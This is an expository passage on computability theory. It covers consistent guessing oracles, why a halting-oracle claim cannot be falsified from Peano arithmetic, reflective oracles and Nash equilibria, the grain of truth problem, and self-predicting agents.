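Taylor argued that no stronger claim is falsifiable for an observer who relies on Peano arithmetic. One such claim is that a box is a halting oracle. We add to Peano arithmetic a symbol for the box's answers and an axiom stating that these answers are always correct. The new theory is consistent, so a guessing oracle can complete it, and an impostor box can take its answers from the completion. Any finite list of these answers is consistent with the new theory, so the observer can never prove from Peano arithmetic that the box is not a halting oracle. The same construction works for any other property of yes-or-no oracles that Peano arithmetic can express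 but cannot rule out.

For example, a machine may run forever even though Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, and the impostor may answer "halts" about such a machine. If the observer asks whether the machine halts within a thousand steps, or within a million, the impostor will correctly answer no each time. These answers are all consistent with the machine halting later.

A reader questioned whether consistency with Peano arithmetic was the right standard. The reader suggested that an observer might adopt a stronger theory because it is simple, which might allow a weaker, probabilistic kind of falsification, and asked how else we came to accept induction. Taylor replied in terms of Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. If we extend it to uncomputable hypotheses, "the box is a halting oracle" probably gets more weight than "the box imitates one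 with a guessing oracle", but only by a constant factor. Taylor considered this a shift in Bayesian evidence, not a falsification.

A stronger theory does not remove the limit either. ZFC can prove that some machines run forever when Peano arithmetic cannot, so an observer who relies on ZFC can expose some additional impostors. But if ZFC is consistent with the claim about the box, a guessing oracle can complete ZFC together with that claim, and the observer cannot expose the resulting impostor.

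Taylor also argued that giving the observer a trusted guessing oracle would not help, because a single completion could supply both the trusted oracle's answers and the box's. Another reader asked what would happen if the two were independent. In that case, the observer can sometimes catch the impostor. Suppose the trusted oracle answers true about a looping machine M, while the box's answers imply that M halts and returns false. If the box were right, the trusted oracle would have had to answer false, so the box must be wrong. Taylor replied that the argument did not cover two separate guessing oracles, and thought it unlikely that two would be more useful than one, but was not sure how to prove it.

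### Translating theories into propositional logic

In April 2024 Taylor used the same completion procedure to translate theories with quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there exists", into propositional logic, which has none. Nested quantifiers can express very hard questions. "M halts" means that there exists a step at which M stops, which a halting oracle can decide. "M halts on every input" means that for every input there exists such a step, which a halting oracle cannot decide in general. Peano arithmetic can express questions with any number of alternations between the two quantifiers. Taylor wanted to show that, as far as proofs are concerned, all of these questions are equivalent to statements about a fixed, low level of computing power.

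The obvious translation of a theory T loses the connections between sentences. It gives each sentence of T its own true-or-false variable and makes the variable an axiom whenever T proves the sentence. If T proves neither G nor ¬G, it still proves "G or ¬G", but the new theory does not prove that at least one of the variables for G and ¬G is true.

Taylor's new theory U instead has variables for a guessing oracle's answers. The variable Q(α, n) means that the oracle answers true about a machine that searches for a proof or disproof of φₙ from T and the assumption α. Whenever such a machine halts, its result becomes an axiom, as in the theory that Taylor built a month later for *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*. The translation of φₙ is a formula Aₙ, which states that the completion procedure accepts φₙ. For φ₁ there are no earlier commitments, so A₁ is the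 variable for a search from T alone. The next formula covers both possible commitments about φ₁:

A₂ = (A₁ ∧ Q(φ₁, 2)) ∨ (¬A₁ ∧ Q(¬φ₁, 2))

Here ∨ means "or". A₃ has to cover four combinations of earlier commitments, A₄ eight, and so on. The formulas soon become enormous when written out, but each one is finite and a program can produce it.

T proves a combination of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" exactly when U proves the same combination of their translations. Suppose first that T proves the combination. Any assignment of truth values that satisfies U's axioms describes a consistent guessing oracle for the search machines, and the completion procedure turns the oracle's answers into a completion of T. The combination is true in every completion of T, so its translation is true in every such assignment and therefore has a proof in U. If T does not prove the combination, some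 model of T makes it false. We can then choose the oracle's answers so that the procedure reproduces the truth values in that model, which makes the translated combination false without violating any axiom of U.

Taylor concluded that, as far as proof theory is concerned, sentences of Peano arithmetic "may as well be referring to" a consistent guessing oracle. People tend to think that an undecidable sentence about numbers still has a definite truth value. It is harder to think this about an oracle's answer on a looping machine, although the axioms don't settle either one.

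A commenter saw no connection between the oracle and the relationship between the two theories, since a program can carry out the translation without the oracle, and a guessing oracle can complete T as easily as U. Taylor answered that U is a set of axioms about an oracle, so the construction never applies an oracle to it. They then discussed how hard U's axioms are to obtain. A program can list them, which is enough for checking proofs, but only a halting oracle can always tell whether a given statement is an axiom. The commenter added that finding truth values that fit all the axioms is itself a consistent guessing task.

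The oracle therefore gives U's variables a meaning, but neither the translation nor the proofs depend on it. Someone who believes that every sentence about whole numbers is definitely true or false can accept the theorem and still reject Taylor's reading, because the translation preserves only what T can prove.

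## How are reflective oracles related to consistent guessing?

A consistent guessing oracle answers questions about machines that consult no oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult that oracle itself, and it has to answer some questions at random. Any reflective oracle can serve as a guessing oracle, and a guessing oracle is enough to compute some reflective oracle.

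### Two players who predict each other

Reflective oracles come from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. One problem in this field is how an agent can reason about a world that contains other agents of the same kind. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

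Suppose both players are Turing machines and each has the other's program. If each simulates the other, it must also simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on forever, so neither ever makes a choice. If the players are deterministic, no method of prediction can be correct for both, because the first would make the choices match and the second would make them differ.

A halting oracle does not help either, because the opponent would consult it too, and it cannot in general predict machines that do so.

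Classical game theory solves the problem by letting players choose at random. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. But game theory treats players as special objects, separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat an opponent as an ordinary part of their environment.

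### The definition and the liar machine

The machines in this theory can flip coins as well as consult an oracle O. A query consists of a machine M and a rational number p from 0 to 1, and it asks roughly whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. As before, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and every M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1:

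- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

Here P(M = 1) is the probability that M returns 1 when it runs with O. If this probability is exactly p, O may give either answer or choose between them at random. Separate calls to O are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

The liar machine M = 1 − O(M, 0.5) queries the oracle O on whether M is more likely to return 1 than 0, then returns the opposite of the answer. If O answers 1 with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

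- If q is below 0.5, M returns 1 with probability above 0.5, so O must always answer 1. Then q would be 1, a contradiction.
- If q is above 0.5, M returns 1 with probability below 0.5, so O must always answer 0. Then q would be 0, a contradiction.
- If q is 0.5, M returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and O may answer at random.

O must therefore answer this query by flipping a fair coin. A deterministic oracle has no consistent answer because swapping true and false changes both values, whereas replacing a probability x with 1 − x leaves 0.5 unchanged. The required probability depends on the threshold. For the machine that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.3), the same reasoning shows that O must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

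Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can meet these conditions for all machines at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the proof that uses tables listing a probability for every machine's output and every oracle answer. Each table has a set of permitted updates, obtained by advancing every machine by one step and answering every query according to the table. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table is one of its own permitted updates, and this table describes a reflective oracle. The theorem requires that any average of two permitted updates to a table is also permitted, which would fail if the oracle could not randomise.

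### Matching Pennies with a reflective oracle

With a reflective oracle, the first player can ask whether the second player's program returns heads with probability greater than 0.5, then play heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The second player can ask the same question about the first player's program and do the opposite. Each program calls the oracle once and stops, so the programs don't simulate each other endlessly.

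If the second player were more likely to choose heads, the first would always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that the second player is more likely to choose tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. So the second player chooses heads with probability 0.5. The first player must do so too, since otherwise the second player would always make the same choice. The two programs together act as a liar machine, and the oracle's coin flips produce the Nash equilibrium.

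Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every reflective oracle makes agents that maximise expected utility play a Nash equilibrium in any game with rational payoffs and finitely many players and actions. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

### Using a reflective oracle to guess

Given an ordinary binary machine M, we can get a valid guess by querying O(M, 0.5). If M returns true, it does so with probability 1, so O must answer 1. If M returns false, O must answer 0. If M runs forever, either answer is a valid guess.

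| Machine | Consistent guessing oracle | Reflective oracle, asked O(M, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, returns true | true | 1 |
| ordinary, returns false | false | 0 |
| ordinary, runs forever | true or false, the same on every call | 0 or 1, possibly different on each call |
| consults the oracle about its own answer and returns the opposite | outside the definition | 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5 |

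Because answers about looping machines may vary, a program that needs consistent guesses has to record each answer and reuse it. Otherwise, a program completing a formal theory might accept a sentence one time and reject it the next.

No program can act as a reflective oracle, even if it can flip coins. If one could, a second program could work through the first one's possible coin flips until it had computed the probability that the first answers 1 to within 0.1, then round the result to 0 or 1. This would solve the consistent guessing problem without an oracle.

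A guessing oracle cannot cover machines that consult it, such as the one in the last row of the table. That machine always halts, so the oracle is not free to guess its output. A reflective oracle has additional freedom when a machine's probability is exactly p, which resolves the liar machine.

The 2015 definition places no conditions on machines that may run forever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) extended the definition to these machines in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Their oracle must answer 1 if the machine returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if the machine returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5, and may give either answer for p from 0.3 to 0.5.

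Wyeth and colleagues also require a single threshold at which the answers switch from 1 to 0, which in this example lies between 0.3 and 0.5, inclusive. A program can find the threshold to any accuracy by trying different values of p. The threshold serves as a completed probability of returning 1, with the probability of running forever divided between the two answers. For an ordinary machine M, the threshold follows the same pattern as the coherent probabilities of "M returns true".

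### How strong are reflective oracles?

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm searches a tree of partial oracles. A partial oracle at level k gives answer probabilities for the first k queries on a list, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. A program can test it by running the machines in those queries for k steps and checking whether their outputs contradict an answer. Every infinite path of partial oracles that pass this test converges to a reflective oracle. The program follows one branch and backtracks whenever it reaches a dead end. Its choices eventually settle on an infinite path, though it cannot tell when they have settled.

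A halting oracle can therefore compute this reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy. This alone does not show that the reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle, because the halting problem is limit-computable too. A program can guess that a machine runs forever and change the guess if the machine halts.

Leike and colleagues show that a limit-computable reflective oracle O is weaker than a halting oracle by building another liar machine. Suppose a machine that consults O could solve the halting problem. A machine T that consults O could then calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that O(T, 0.5) is 1. Let T return 0 if the result is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. T's output is certain, so O must predict it with certainty, which means the true probability is either 0 or 1. An estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to tell which, so T returns the opposite of O's prediction,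 a contradiction.

So no single machine solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle. This result from 2016 already implies Taylor's 2024 theorem. If a machine S solved the halting problem with every guessing oracle, we could run S with guesses taken from a reflective oracle, recording each answer for reuse. S would then solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

The tree of partial oracles also helps show that computing the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle is exactly as hard as consistent guessing. Its branches can be written as true-false sequences, and a program can carry out all the tests, so it is an infinite computable tree of the kind discussed earlier. A guessing oracle can compute an infinite path through any such tree, so every guessing oracle can compute the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle. Conversely, rounding a reflective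 oracle's answer probabilities for the queries O(M, 0.5) gives consistent guesses. By the low basis theorem, the tree also has a low infinite path, so some reflective oracles are low.

This argument needs the 2016 definition. A program can confirm that a machine returns 1 with probability greater than p by working through enough of the machine's possible coin flips and oracle answers. Testing the 2015 conditions directly would require confirming that a machine halts with probability 1, which a program cannot do in general. Any oracle that satisfies the 2016 definition also satisfies the 2015 one.

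A guessing oracle cannot cover machines that consult it, but it can compute a reflective oracle O that covers machines that consult O. These two facts are consistent because O covers only those machines, and they receive random answers, not the probabilities behind them. A machine that consults the guessing oracle directly can calculate those probabilities, so it could build the liar machine T, but O's guarantees don't cover that machine.

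Other reflective oracles are far stronger. Wyeth and colleagues show that for a machine that never halts, we can choose any answers we like, and some reflective oracle will give them. For example, suppose a machine reads the text of a program and then runs forever. Some reflective oracle answers 1 about this machine if the program halts and 0 if it does not, so it solves the halting problem. The always-false guessing oracle can solve it for a similar reason.

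Wyeth and colleagues also ask whether any uncomputable probability distribution over infinite sequences is available with every reflective oracle. The answer is no for a distribution that puts all its probability on one uncomputable sequence. By cone avoidance, some guessing oracle cannot compute that sequence, so the reflective oracles it computes cannot either.

### A list that survives its own diagonal

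No program can list exactly the programs that return true or false on every input. If F(i, n) were the output of the ith program on the list on input n, the program that returns the opposite of F(n, n) would always halt but would not be on it.

A reflective oracle makes a similar list possible for randomised machines. Let F(i, n) be the completed probability that the ith machine returns 1 on input n. Every machine has a well-defined entry for every input, and machines that halt with probability 1 keep their original probabilities. The function 1 − F(n, n) is on the list at some position d, so F(d, d) = 1 − F(d, d). This is not a contradiction, because F(d, d) can be 0.5.

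The result is a partial converse to a theorem of William Lawvere, which implies that a list can contain every function into a set of values only if every transformation of those values leaves some value fixed. Swapping true and false leaves neither fixed, but every continuous transformation of the interval from 0 to 1 leaves some value fixed. With a reflective oracle, such a list exists for all functions into this interval that machines with the oracle can compute.

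### The grain of truth problem

Such a list is useful in game theory. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly and learn each other's strategies by Bayesian updating. If each player initially assigns some probability, called a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies in the class they face.

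Some small classes of strategies contain the best responses to uncertainty about their own members. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. The class of all computable strategies also lacks it, because a player who considers all of them generally needs an uncomputable strategy to respond optimally.

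Wyeth and colleagues use the class of strategies that randomised machines can compute with a fixed reflective oracle.

1. The completed probabilities make every machine on a list of all machines a usable strategy, so a player can give each one some initial probability.
2. A machine with the oracle can compute a single strategy that represents these beliefs.
3. To find a best response, a machine estimates the value of each action and uses the oracle to compare them. If two values are exactly equal, the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm.

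The best response therefore belongs to the class, and each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round come to choose each side with probability close to one half, though Bayesian reasoning does not require a player to randomise.

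Bayesian players who do not know the game may avoid exploring because they believe it is too dangerous. In this case, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and picks again. With a limit-computable reflective oracle, these strategies are limit-computable too. Leike and colleagues had already proved convergence for such players in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues say that the earlier paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly.

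All these results assume that every player uses the same reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers do well if both keep left or both keep right. Both keep left under one reflective oracle and right under another. If they use different oracles, they collide, even though each responded correctly to what it predicted the other would do. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for real players. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

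### Agents and predictors that model themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of their world. If such an agent believes that its opponent may be a copy of it, its own choice to cooperate is evidence that the opponent will cooperate. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if each initially gives enough weight to the possibility that the other is a copy.

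A reflective oracle is free to divide a machine's probability of running forever among its possible outputs. Meulemans and colleagues consider this a conceptual drawback because it lets looping machines contribute arbitrarily to the agent's beliefs, though they note that predictions still converge to the truth when the real world is computable. They also propose an alternative oracle, which answers questions about one fixed mixture of all machines that consult it and leaves out the probability of running forever. However, this oracle requires all agents to share the same initial beliefs. It also limits the number of oracle calls each agent can make per action, which rules out optimal planning over an infinite future.

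Prediction raises the same problem of self-reference even without actions. Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis, but no program can compute its forecasts, so a hypothesis that uses those forecasts may not be included. The problem remains if both the hypotheses and the predictor have a halting oracle, or any other deterministic oracle, because programs with that oracle still can't compute the new predictor's forecasts. With a reflective oracle, the predictor can be one of its own hypotheses.

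Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle learns that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, even when an adversary chooses the other bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, although a normalised version does learn it. With a reflective oracle, the predictor's hypotheses include one that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the other bits. The predictor's total loss can exceed this hypothesis's loss by only a bounded amount. The two have the same loss on the adversary's bits, so the predictor's total loss on the repeated bits is finite. Its probability for the correct repeated bit therefore tends to 1.

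### Oracles with a time limit

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a computable version of reflective oracles that answers questions only about machines with limited running time. A fixed limit on each machine's own running time is not enough, because a machine could simulate another for a while, then ask the oracle about a copy of itself with a longer limit. By repeating this, a chain of short computations could determine the output of any machine that halts, however long it takes. The proposal therefore prevents the time limit from growing along a chain of oracle calls. The post's author called the work "super-preliminary", and a commenter found the existence proof not yet rigorous but expected it to work.
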